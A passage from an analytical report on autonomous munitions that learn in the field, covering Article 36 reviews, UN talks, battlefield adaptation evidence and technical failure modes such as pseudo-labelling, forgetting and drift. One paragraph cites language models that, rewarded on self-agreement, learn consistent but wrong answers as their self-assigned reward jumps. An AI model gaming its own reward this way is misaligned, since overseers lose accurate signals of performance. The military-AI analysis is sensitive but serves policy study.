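However, reviewing a weapon only after it has changed defeats the preventive purpose of Article 36. If a munition learns on Monday night to strike buses and lawyers do not examine it until Friday, it may have flown for three days in a condition that nobody had reviewed.

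McFarland and Assaad conclude that each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. A series of such reviews would satisfy Article 36, provided the reviewers could be sufficiently certain that the weapon would not develop behaviour outside the scope of one review before the next. That certainty requires someone to limit how much the weapon can learn and match the limit to the review dates.

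A simplified calculation shows why faster learning requires more frequent reviews. Suppose the munition may strike at a score of 0.80, the highest score the classifier gives any bus in the army's tests is 0.60, and engineers can guarantee that one night's training never raises a bus's score by more than 0.01. A bus could reach the threshold after 20 nights (0.60 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.80), so a review can cover at most 19 nights. If the cap were 0.05 a night, a bus could reach the threshold after four nights, and a review could cover at most three.

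Whether engineers can guarantee such a cap is a separate technical question, and a cap that holds on test pictures might not hold for every real bus. The legal argument also leaves much to judgement, because Article 36 sets no figure for how certain a reviewer must be, and two honest reviewers could disagree about which behaviours a munition might "reasonably" learn in a month.

### When learning calls for a new review

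McFarland and Assaad distinguish between optimising and modifying. A weapon optimises when it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal without adding to the risk of unlawful behaviour. They think this needs no new legal review, though one may still be prudent. Learning that goes further counts as modifying and does need a review, for example if it creates a new type of risk to civilians or increases an existing one.

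Their example is a weapon that locates and shoots targets. It can learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, because this improves its aim without changing its goal, but it must not learn to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if that would destroy more targets.

Two of the munition cases are fairly clear. A munition that learns to recognise tanks under tyres, and treats everything else as before, has been optimised. One that learns to strike trucks, which its approval did not cover, needs a new review. A third learns to score any large heap of tyres as a tank. Its goal is still to destroy tanks, so a reviewer who looked only at the goal would approve it, but it now dives at farmyards, which raises the risk to civilians. McFarland and Assaad's second condition, about legal risk, catches this case and is therefore more useful than the condition about the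 goal.

More commonly, perhaps, learning would bring a mixture of benefits and harms. Imagine the following invented test results.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on 100 tyre-covered tanks | 10 | 70 |
| Mistaken strikes on 1,000 civilian vehicles | 1 | 3 |
| Mistaken strikes per tank struck | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The munition now makes fewer mistakes for every tank it hits, but it hits three times as many civilian vehicles as before. An army might call this an improvement because it could destroy the same number of tanks with less harm. A driver on the same road, however, is in more danger. On McFarland and Assaad's wording, this increase in the degree of risk to civilians should trigger a review. The choice between the two measures affects only whether a review is required, and the review might well approve the change.

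It also cannot be applied by looking at the training program, because all three munitions ran the same program on the night they changed. The army has to test the results to find out which of them optimised, so it does much of the work of a review before deciding whether to hold one.

Boothby would let a weapon learn to recognise civilians and other protected persons or objects more reliably, because that makes unlawful attacks less likely, but would not let it learn to loosen limits that its makers set to reflect targeting law. For learning that falls between these cases, Boothby wants testing to establish how the weapon's learning is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

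This asymmetry is a sensible rule for designers. An army could let a munition learn new reasons to hold fire but no new reasons to strike. But that would not have solved the tyre problem, because those munitions needed to strike something they had been ignoring. In an ordinary classifier, the same weights also produce the scores for buses, trucks and tanks, so training that improves the recognition of buses can shift the score of an ambulance in the wrong direction. The last part of Boothby's proposal calls for a check on all possible learning outcomes, which McFarland and Assaad describe as infeasible.

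### Continuous checks on 500 munitions

Vestner and Rossi proposed in 2021 that much of the checking be done while the weapon is in use. An authority would first certify the weapon for a limited set of situations and openly accept that the certification was incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon continuously and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi expect this to stop unpredictable behaviour from leading to violations of the law, and to give commanders a way to keep control of a weapon they would otherwise be reluctant to use.

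Continuous monitoring would catch a bad change sooner than periodic reviews, which may be its greatest advantage over them. But detecting a violation only when the munition dives at a bus is too late to protect the passengers. To serve the preventive purpose of Article 36, the checks must either run on the changed classifier before its next flight or block a strike before it happens.

Scale is a harder objection. McFarland and Assaad ask how reviewers would reach weapons in a combat zone, where the experts would come from, and how anyone could examine every weapon in a large force if each had learned from its own experience. If a lawyer and a tester needed only an hour for each of the 500 munitions, reviewing one night's learning would take them 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, and the munitions would learn again the next night.

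Automation could reduce the burden of legal review. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested in 2017 that a learning weapon might report its own changes, so that its user would know when it needed a new review. The army could run a standard set of pictures through each munition every morning and send only worrying results to a lawyer. Somebody would still have to choose the pictures and define a worrying result, and a lawyer would have to accept those choices in advance. Legal review would then shift from individual weapons to the procedure that screens them. Article 36 prescribes no method of review, so it does not forbid this, but the state remains responsible for the review's conclusion.

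### Updates made within hours

Central retraining avoids having 500 different classifiers, but legal review may still be too slow. McKee and Colclough, both army lawyers, explain in a Lieber Institute article that under US Army policy, a weapon's original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers modify the fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. A single office, the National Security Law Division, must then review the weapon again. They call this arrangement a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine.

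Whether an update needs a new legal review depends on its effect, not on how quickly it was made. Retraining the munitions to recognise targets hidden by tyres does not change their intended use. If tests show that they strike the same kinds of object as before, with similar risk to bystanders, the existing legal opinion should still hold. If the tests show strikes on tyre heaps, the army can anticipate a new effect and needs a new opinion. An army that lacked the time to run the tests could truthfully say that it anticipated no new effects, so a rule that relied on its answer would give armies a reason not to test.

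McKee and Colclough do not say where retraining crosses the line. They want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and they propose three reforms to make reviews faster:

- Legal advisers in the units would write preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matured.
- Headquarters would review a base system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it.
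- A streamlined board would fast-track urgent cases, using AI to screen and rank them.

The second proposal fits central retraining best, because the people who know what the enemy did the day before would also decide whether the previous legal opinion still applied. But they would be under pressure to return the weapon to combat. None of the three proposals would provide a daily legal opinion on every munition.

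Australia, a party to the Protocol, has a similar gap. Its March 2026 policy on military AI repeats the duty to review all new weapons. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it is still unsettled whether software that recommends targets needs another Article 36 review when its model is updated, retrained or replaced. The article proposes that the defence department publish criteria for when such a review is required.

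### The Red Cross, China and Britain

The ICRC treats learning as a question of predictability. In August 2026 it asked states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons to keep a ban on using them where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also supports requirements that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable, and that testing include realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC sees the ban as putting into practice an existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

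A commander who launches a munition after its twelfth night of training has to anticipate what the twelfth version of its classifier will strike. The requirement does not rule out learning as such, but it would be difficult to meet because test results from the original version are weak evidence of what the twelfth will do.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use before the strike. The restriction would not change the munitions' present target list, and a learning munition would not have to make the hardest judgements as long as it could still tell a tank from a bus.

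China has addressed learning more directly. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2022 paper used the same five to define the category it considers unacceptable. One is evolution, which means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect. The others are lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, and indiscriminate effects. The papers appear to count a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five. If so, China's position restricts learning much less than the word "evolution" suggests, because a munition that a supervisor can call back falls outside the unacceptable category however much it learns.

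Britain relies on general standards of human involvement. JSP 936, the defence ministry's November 2024 rulebook on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", as The Cove reports. Neither phrase makes clear whether a munition may retrain itself overnight. A supervisor could watch every flight and be able to stop every attack without knowing that overnight training had changed how the classifier scores buses.

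### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties take decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should also review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have.

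Mission parameters presumably include the area marked on the map and the types of target. A munition that learned to recognise tanks covered with tyres would change neither, so the first clause would have allowed that learning. The second would probably have required a review, because the training is meant to change how the munition identifies targets. Both clauses used the word "should", so neither would have created a firm obligation.

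Participants had already raised concerns in January about the word "significantly" and about the continuous updating of AI systems, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). During the final session, the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", calling the older wording unhelpfully ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is no easier to measure than "substantially differ" in the American directive.

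The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after cutting much of the language that bore on learning. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the report with the June draft. According to the article, the group had dropped the clause on changing targets or mission parameters without human approval, the clause on reviewing modifications, the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the requirements of predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

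Turkey objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems such as AI. Pakistan replied that it was asking only for predictable systems, not absolute predictability. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel opposed the wording on anticipated effects, arguing that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack. In Israel's view, lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria answered that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection and reflected existing law.

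Israel's argument is weaker for a learning weapon than for a fixed one. An attacker can make a reasonable estimate with a fixed munition because testers have measured how often it makes mistakes. If the munition has since retrained itself, the information available before the attack may not include a test of the current version, and the army is in that position by choice.

It is not entirely clear what happened to the clause on mission parameters. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate referred to a paragraph 36D shortly before the group adopted the report, and said that it did not prevent autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This suggests that some version of the clause was in the text until the last evening and may have survived in a different form. Turkey also mentioned a paragraph 37 on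 legal reviews, which it understood to apply only according to each state's own obligations. Such a paragraph gives a state outside the Protocol no new duty to review anything.

The report may also widen what legal reviews must cover. It describes weapons and other components as a single lethal autonomous weapon system if they are "operating together" and can select and engage a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts required functional integration, a closer link between the parts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that, under the looser wording, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review because it can contribute to an attack. If the munitions pooled their learning through a central computer, that computer could count as such equipment. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

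By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the group's text, and 130 had expressed general support for a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But states at the convention's review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Because decisions need consensus, either country could also block a future clause on weapons that learn.

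## What is the case for letting weapons adapt in the field?

American policy and the law of armed conflict both put the burden on whoever wants to change an approved weapon. Supporters of adaptation answer that an unchanged weapon gets worse as the enemy studies it and changes tactics, because its trained model is less accurate on pictures or signals unlike its training data. The army can prepare a correction, but this takes time, and jamming may keep the correction from reaching a weapon already in the field. Until it arrives, the weapon misses targets and may also strike things it should leave alone. Supporters argue that a weapon that learned from what it encountered could correct itself during the mission.

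The evidence is good for most of this argument but weaker for the last step. Many of the examples people cite are weapons that received new software quickly but did no learning themselves.

### The pace of change in Ukraine

In summer 2025 Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to an early 2026 report by CEPA, a Washington think tank. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 people in Ukraine and Australia, also describes innovation cycles of weeks. In 2023 small attack drones mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers along the front could not cover the whole range.

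Software changes about as fast. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, the makers of one Russian flight-control program have released updates every month or even every two weeks, apparently with steady advice from the front.

These figures show how soon a fixed weapon can fall behind, but many of the changes were in hardware, which learning cannot replace. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras. Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to a large share of its drones. Retraining would have achieved little, since the old cameras' pictures showed mostly fog.

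*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army Journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes a case closer to the tyres on tanks. In mid-2022 Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer engineers elsewhere, who retrained the model on new pictures and issued a patch within days. This was an informal kind of central retraining. West and colleagues admire the speed but warn that such fixes can bypass quality checks and leave units with different versions.

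### How much accuracy a model loses

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, gives an example of distribution shift: a model trained to predict repairs on desert vehicles may do worse when the army uses it elsewhere. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from SwRI, an American research institute that builds models to identify raw radio signals, calls such models "highly sensitive" to changes in surroundings and equipment. Neither source measures the loss in performance, and armies have a reason to keep such figures secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which disguises work.

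Civilian researchers have measured how much worse image recognition performs in unfamiliar conditions. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu and colleagues collected photographs of household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Image recognition models of the time performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on them than on standard tests. Newer models do better, so the figure is a poor estimate for a weapon built today. But nobody had arranged those objects to fool a particular model, as an enemy would. West and colleagues recount an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. An army needs to know the most an enemy can degrade a weapon's performance, which an average over unfamiliar pictures doesn't measure.

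A drop in accuracy can also endanger civilians. An official at the Pentagon's AI centre told GAO that a failed model for precision strikes could lead to the unintended targeting of a civilian. Suppose families fleeing a town tie mattresses to the roofs of their cars, and the munitions' classifier, which was not trained on such cars, scores them 0.83 for "tank". All 500 munitions will have this fault until somebody changes the classifier, so keeping the software fixed also carries a risk.

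However, the army could also ground the munitions, or keep them away from roads that civilians use, until a laboratory had corrected the fault. This would protect the families, at some military disadvantage. A munition that destroys itself when it hits a family's car also cannot learn from that mistake. The risk to civilians is a strong reason to detect errors early and correct them quickly, but it favours learning on the weapon only if the army cannot stop using the weapon in the meantime.

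### Jammed links

Most drones need a continuous link to an operator. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande call this the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because a drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course. This is a good argument for autonomy but a weaker one for learning, since a munition with a fixed classifier can also search for tanks without a link.

Jamming blocks an update only if the weapon is away from base when it needs one. A technician can load a new classifier onto the 500 munitions by cable before they take off. Weapons that stay out longer need a good enough connection to receive updates. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it has sent over-the-air software updates to the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships deployed in the Red Sea, to help them counter drones and missiles. A small aircraft deep in enemy territory could not rely on such a connection.

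### Radar signals that nobody has seen before

The best evidence for letting weapons adapt during a mission comes from electronic warfare. A military aircraft typically compares the radar signals it receives with a library of known threats and uses a prepared response, such as a jamming signal. This worked well while radars changed slowly, but newer radars can generate unfamiliar signals in software and switch between them quickly.

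In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) found that the Air Force would have to update its equipment in real time or within a few minutes to counter the most agile radars. They found that in practice, even an urgent data update for a single known threat could take weeks or months, and a typical change to the flight software took nearly two years. According to Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Karen Haigh, who has written a textbook on the subject, warned that unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute, which is faster than any laboratory could respond.

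The Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, or ARC, was an attempt to solve this. Its sponsor was DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which wanted aircraft to do the following in flight:

1. Isolate an unknown radar signal from the others around it.
2. Work out what threat the radar poses.
3. Create and transmit a signal to counter it.
4. Judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure worked.

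DARPA awarded BAE Systems $13.3 million for the third phase, according to Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* (2016).

Accounts differ on whether ARC learns on the aircraft. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency was using AI "to learn in real-time" what an enemy radar was doing, according to The National Interest. But Vedula and colleagues list ARC under adaptive systems, which mainly handle variations that engineers can anticipate. They reserve "cognitive" for systems that can retrain or learn during use. Haigh (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, requiring a cognitive system to learn from its own actions on the timescale of a mission. ARC was meant to change its jamming in flight, but DARPA's summary does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether the underlying model would change too.

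Two patents show how much the designs can differ. *Radar electronic countermeasures without a threat database* describes a system that learns on the platform by grouping incoming radar pulses, building a model of each emitter in flight and using the measured effect of its jamming to adjust the next attempt. *Realtime selection of electronic countermeasures against unknown, ambiguous or unresponsive radar threats* describes a system that picks a countermeasure from a list verified in advance and fills in its settings, so it can respond to an unfamiliar signal without learning anything. Neither patent is evidence that anyone has fielded the design.

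Progress towards fielding has been slow, at least in public. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an undated interview, ARC's manager Paul Tilghman predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. In 2023 Vedula and colleagues still considered such systems limited in their capabilities. The Air Force requested $44.3 million for a new development programme in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*.

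Updates have become much faster. In a test of 30 sorties, engineers changed the software of the Angry Kitten jamming pod, which American F-16s later carried in combat over Iran in 2026, within hours and confirmed the improvement in flight the next day, according to AFRL's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. Trevithick (2026), in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*, reports that a satellite link on a larger aircraft has since allowed near-real-time updates between sorties, a process that used to take several days. Engineers on board that aircraft have also changed jamming techniques during a flight. People still make these changes, and Trevithick calls a system that could make them by itself in the middle of a mission the "holy grail" of the field.

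Lockheed Martin tested a quick form of central retraining on the F-35 fighter in Project Overwatch, which it announced in February 2026. An AI model on the aircraft helped identify radars and other emitters. After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Those minutes cover only the retraining, which may not be the slowest part of an update in service. The company paid for the project itself, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It did not explain in its announcement how the retrained model was tested before it flew.

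### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. In December 2022 it flew 12 tests with AI agents from two programmes, one for dogfighting and one for combat at longer range. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. The team for longer-range combat could also revise its agents using data from a flight and fly the new versions within hours.

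The next year the dogfighting agents flew against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. These accounts describe engineers revising the AI between flights and do not report that it retrained itself in the air. The X-62A is therefore an example of fast reissue, and it is impressive because the software was flying an aircraft with people in it.

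The conditions were favourable, though, because safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any moment, but never had to during the dogfights. An official on the longer-range programme also credited the aircraft's safety trip system for the quick turnaround. A munition has no pilot to take over, and the tests did not require the AI to tell a tank from a bus. The X-62A shows that engineers can revise and fly an AI within hours when a pilot or an independent safety system can stop it. An army would need a substitute for those safeguards before it could issue new targeting software as quickly.

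### Thirty days, three days or three hours

A constructed example illustrates the value of faster updates. Suppose the army's munitions make 100 attacks a day and 80 succeed. The enemy introduces a countermeasure that cuts this to 30, and a new classifier restores it to 80. Each day of delay then means 50 fewer successful attacks. The delay runs from when the countermeasure first appears until the new classifier is on the munitions, so it includes collecting pictures, training, testing, any re-review and delivery.

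The last column of the table shows the average success rate if the enemy brings in a new countermeasure every 14 days, the fast end of Bendett's range, and each one defeats the previous fix. The average is 80 minus 50 times the share of each 14-day cycle spent waiting. A three-day delay gives 80 − 50 × 3/14, or about 69 per cent.

| Time until the fix arrives | Successful attacks lost in the first 30 days | Average success rate with a new countermeasure every 14 days |
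|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,500 | 30% |
| 3 days | 150 | 69% |
| 3 hours | About 6 | 79.6% |
| Immediately | 0 | 80% |

Cutting the update delay from 30 days to three recovers 90 per cent of the lost attacks, and cutting it to three hours recovers 99.6 per cent. Munitions that learned instantly and perfectly would make only about six more successful attacks per countermeasure than munitions updated within three hours. They would make 150 more than munitions updated within three days, which is worth having. An army that takes 30 days would never catch up with an enemy who changes its countermeasures every two weeks.

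The result depends on how often the enemy changes. If it introduced a new countermeasure every day, three-hour updates would give an average of about 74 per cent, and three-day updates would always arrive too late. If it could switch every hour, even three-hour updates would arrive too late. A radar can change that quickly, but a tank crew covering its vehicle with tyres probably can't.

The three-hour figure is optimistic, because the munitions make only 12 or 13 attacks in that time, which would give the laboratory little to learn from. But a munition learning on its own would have even less. With 500 munitions making 100 attacks a day in total, each averages one attack every five days. If a classifier needed pictures from 20 attacks on covered tanks, a laboratory collecting them from the whole fleet would have enough in about five hours. A single munition would need 100 days, if it survived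 its attacks. The munitions could learn faster by sharing their pictures or adjustments, but they would need radio links, and the argument for learning on the weapon assumes that the enemy may be jamming those.

Much of the speed that supporters attribute to on-platform learning would come from skipping tests. If training takes an hour and testing takes three days, a munition that trains itself and flies again the same evening has skipped the three days of testing, which a laboratory could also do. To compare the two methods fairly, an army should assume the same amount of testing for both.

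### What only learning on the weapon could supply

On-platform learning has a clear advantage only when something unexpected happens during a mission, the weapon cannot wait for an update, and none of its prepared responses works. The weapon also needs some way to tell whether its new response is better. A jammer can get this feedback from the enemy radar, which may lose track of the aircraft or change its signal, but a munition that flies past a tank because it is covered with tyres gets no feedback that it missed a target.

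The case is therefore strongest for jamming, which does not normally kill anyone. Tilghman told AFCEA that electronic warfare was a good place to develop AI because the AI was not controlling a lethal system and could correct a bad decision almost immediately. That understates the danger to an aircrew whose jammer responds incorrectly, but the risk falls mainly on the side that chose to use the jammer. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some autonomous jamming of equipment from the senior review, so on-platform learning is most useful where US policy is relatively permissive.

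The case for adaptation is weaker when it changes how a weapon chooses what to strike. West and colleagues, who want armed forces to adapt their robots quickly, call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". They recommend updating the robots between engagements, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation.

A long patrol out of contact is probably the best counterexample. Imagine an armed uncrewed submarine that stays submerged for 60 days and identifies ships by sound. On day 10 the enemy changes the sound of its ships, and the submarine stops recognising them. It could receive a slow radio signal, but at 300 bits a second a new file of 25 million 32-bit weights would take about 31 days to arrive. A correction to a few thousand weights would take only minutes, but a laboratory would need recordings of the new sound and would have to find a correction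 that small. If the laboratory had no recordings, the submarine would have to learn from its own, return to port, or fail to recognise the enemy's ships for the remaining 50 days.

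## What can go wrong when a weapon learns from the battlefield?

A submarine that trains on its own recordings has nobody aboard to say which ship made which sound. It would have to train on its own guesses and rely on most of them being right. Training can also make a weapon fail to recognise things it used to recognise, its accuracy can decline over long use, an enemy can influence what it learns, and weapons that began identical can end up behaving differently. Researchers have measured most of these effects, though mainly on civilian pictures. Some of them also occur when a laboratory retrains a classifier centrally.

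### Training on guesses

The training rule needs a right answer to compare with each score. A person supplies that answer in a laboratory, but there is usually nobody to do so in combat. The common substitute is a pseudo-label, which is the classifier's own best guess that the training program treats as correct.

To keep the sums short, suppose the classifier chooses only between "tank" and "not a tank". It gives a tank under tyres 0.55, so its best guess is "tank", and training pushes the score towards 1. In this simple case the rule acts on the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)):

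new log-odds = old log-odds + learning rate × (1 − score)

With a learning rate of 0.5, far larger than engineers would use, the first step raises the log-odds from 0.20 to 0.43 and the score from 0.55 to 0.60. After eight steps on similar pictures, the score is 0.81, above the 0.80 needed to strike, so the munition's own learning has fixed the tyre problem.

But the procedure strengthens the first guess whether it was right or wrong. A heap of tyres that starts at 0.55 also rises to 0.81. A covered tank that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.19, because the first guess was "not a tank".

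Engineers can filter the data so that the program skips pictures the classifier labels with low confidence. A cut-off of 0.80 removes the heap of tyres, but it also removes the covered tanks, which were the reason for learning. It keeps the cars with mattresses on their roofs, which the classifier scored at 0.83, and training on those pictures raises the classifier's confidence that the cars are tanks.

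Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. Results improved at first. With longer training, accuracy on separate test questions collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that if the majority answer is wrong, the right one can disappear from the model's attempts early in training. Newer safeguards reduce the bias, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. These models answered questions rather than looking for tanks, so the figures don't carry over to munitions,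 but a rise in a munition's own confidence scores is probably not evidence that it is improving either.

A laboratory can also use automatic labels, but people there can check them. For *Learning on the Fly* (Nae, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), a large model labelled 14,400 video frames to train a small detector for indoor drones. Reviewers then corrected the labels on about 200 frames. A drone labelling its own pictures in flight would have trained on those mistakes, and it would not have had the large model to do the labelling.

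### Forgetting

Training can make a model less accurate even when every example is labeled correctly. The model uses the same weights to score every category, so if a munition trains for a week only on tanks, its scores for ambulances change too, and nothing in the training calculation keeps them accurate. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

A detector retrained on new objects can completely lose its ability to recognise old ones. In *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025), researchers trained a small object detector on ten kinds of everyday object and then on ten more. After the second round, it scored 72.8 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for the new objects and 0.0 for the old ones, which, in the dataset's alphabetical order, include buses and cars. This is probably partly because old objects appeared without labels in the new pictures, so the detector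 learned to treat them as background. The same problem would arise if a weapon were retrained on pictures that contained ambulances but had labels only for tanks.

Radar images of military vehicles provide similar evidence. *IncSAR* (2024) trained several methods to recognise four vehicle types, then added six more, one at a time. One method's accuracy fell from 85.5 per cent to 33.7. Forgetting does not explain the whole drop, because telling ten types apart is harder than telling four apart. But the paper's own method, which froze the main networks after the first four types and updated just a final stage, fell only from 100 per cent to 99.2. All the methods were given correct labels, which a munition in combat would not have.

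The best-tested remedy is replay, mixing some old pictures into each round of training. In the everyday-objects experiment, replaying 800 stored pictures and adding a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs raised the score on the first ten objects from 0.0 to 73.5, with the new ones at 72.3. The choice of pictures matters as well as the number. Nae and colleagues taught their detector five classes in turn while replaying 5 per cent of the old pictures. The average score was 61 when they chose the pictures at random and 83 when they chose those on which the detector had got worse. When they replayed 25 per cent, learning new classes no longer lowered the average score on earlier ones.

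Replay suits a weapon fairly well, since the old pictures come from the laboratory already labelled. A munition could carry several hundred pictures of ambulances and buses if it had enough memory. On a tiny processor with 64 kilobytes to spare, the method in *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) only reduced forgetting from 85.3 per cent to 66.7 on one test, although it eliminated forgetting on a shorter one. Forgetting is also harder to prevent when a detector learns new classes in more steps. When the everyday-objects detector learned its last five classes one by one, the best method scored 60.7 overall, compared with 78.5 for a detector trained on everything at once.

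A detector can learn new objects without forgetting old ones. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), a detector retrained to find fruit kept nearly all its earlier ability with no safeguard against forgetting. But nobody can tell from the training program alone whether a detector will forget, so testers have to check the old classes after each round of retraining, including those the weapon must never strike.

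### Slow decline during use

Test-time adaptation means using unlabelled inputs to adjust a trained model while it is in use. Many of these methods train the model to give more confident answers, and they often help at first. Until 2023, researchers had mostly tested them on runs too short to show what happened later.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a longer test in *RDumb*. They applied two kinds of damage to ordinary photographs, such as blur and noise, and gradually strengthened one while weakening the other, much as fog might turn to rain. The 27 runs covered three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orderings of the damage types. Each run had 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the usual test. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a common image classifier labelled correctly.

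| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent (trains for confidence, no safeguard) | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (restores a few original weights at every step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA (filters pictures and stays near the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Recalculated averages only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| RDumb (restores all original weights every 1,000 steps) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

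All but one of the existing training methods ended up worse than the unchanged model. The exception, EATA, also did worse than the unchanged model on a different type of network. The row for recalculated averages shows a form of the recalibration described earlier. This method recalculates the averages for each batch of pictures and carries nothing forward, so errors cannot build up.

Periodic resets did best because they removed accumulated errors with little loss of accuracy. The loss was small because the underlying method's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 pictures and then fell more slowly than it had risen. For a weapon, a full reset also restores the approved file, which passes its hash check until the next training step.

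Newer methods have raised accuracy without removing the danger. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) repeated the test in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, using methods published as late as 2025. One of these, REM, raised the accuracy of a newer type of network from 54.9 to 66.2 per cent on the easy level but lowered it from 14.8 to 11.0 per cent on the hard one. A munition cannot reliably detect which level it is on. Lim and colleagues' own method resets the model when its answers concentrate on a few labels, and at first restores only the layers nearest the output. On the hard level, with the older network, it reached 22.2 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent for resets at fixed intervals.

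Some of the best-known safeguards only delay the decline. In a common design, a "student" model trains on the guesses of a "teacher" model whose weights are a slow average of the student's own. Each step typically sets the teacher's weights to 99.9 per cent of their previous values plus 0.1 per cent of the student's. After *n* steps, the original weights make up 0.999 to the power *n* of the teacher, or about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and under 1 per cent after 5,000. By then the student's mistakes have shaped the teacher, so the student is training on worse guesses.

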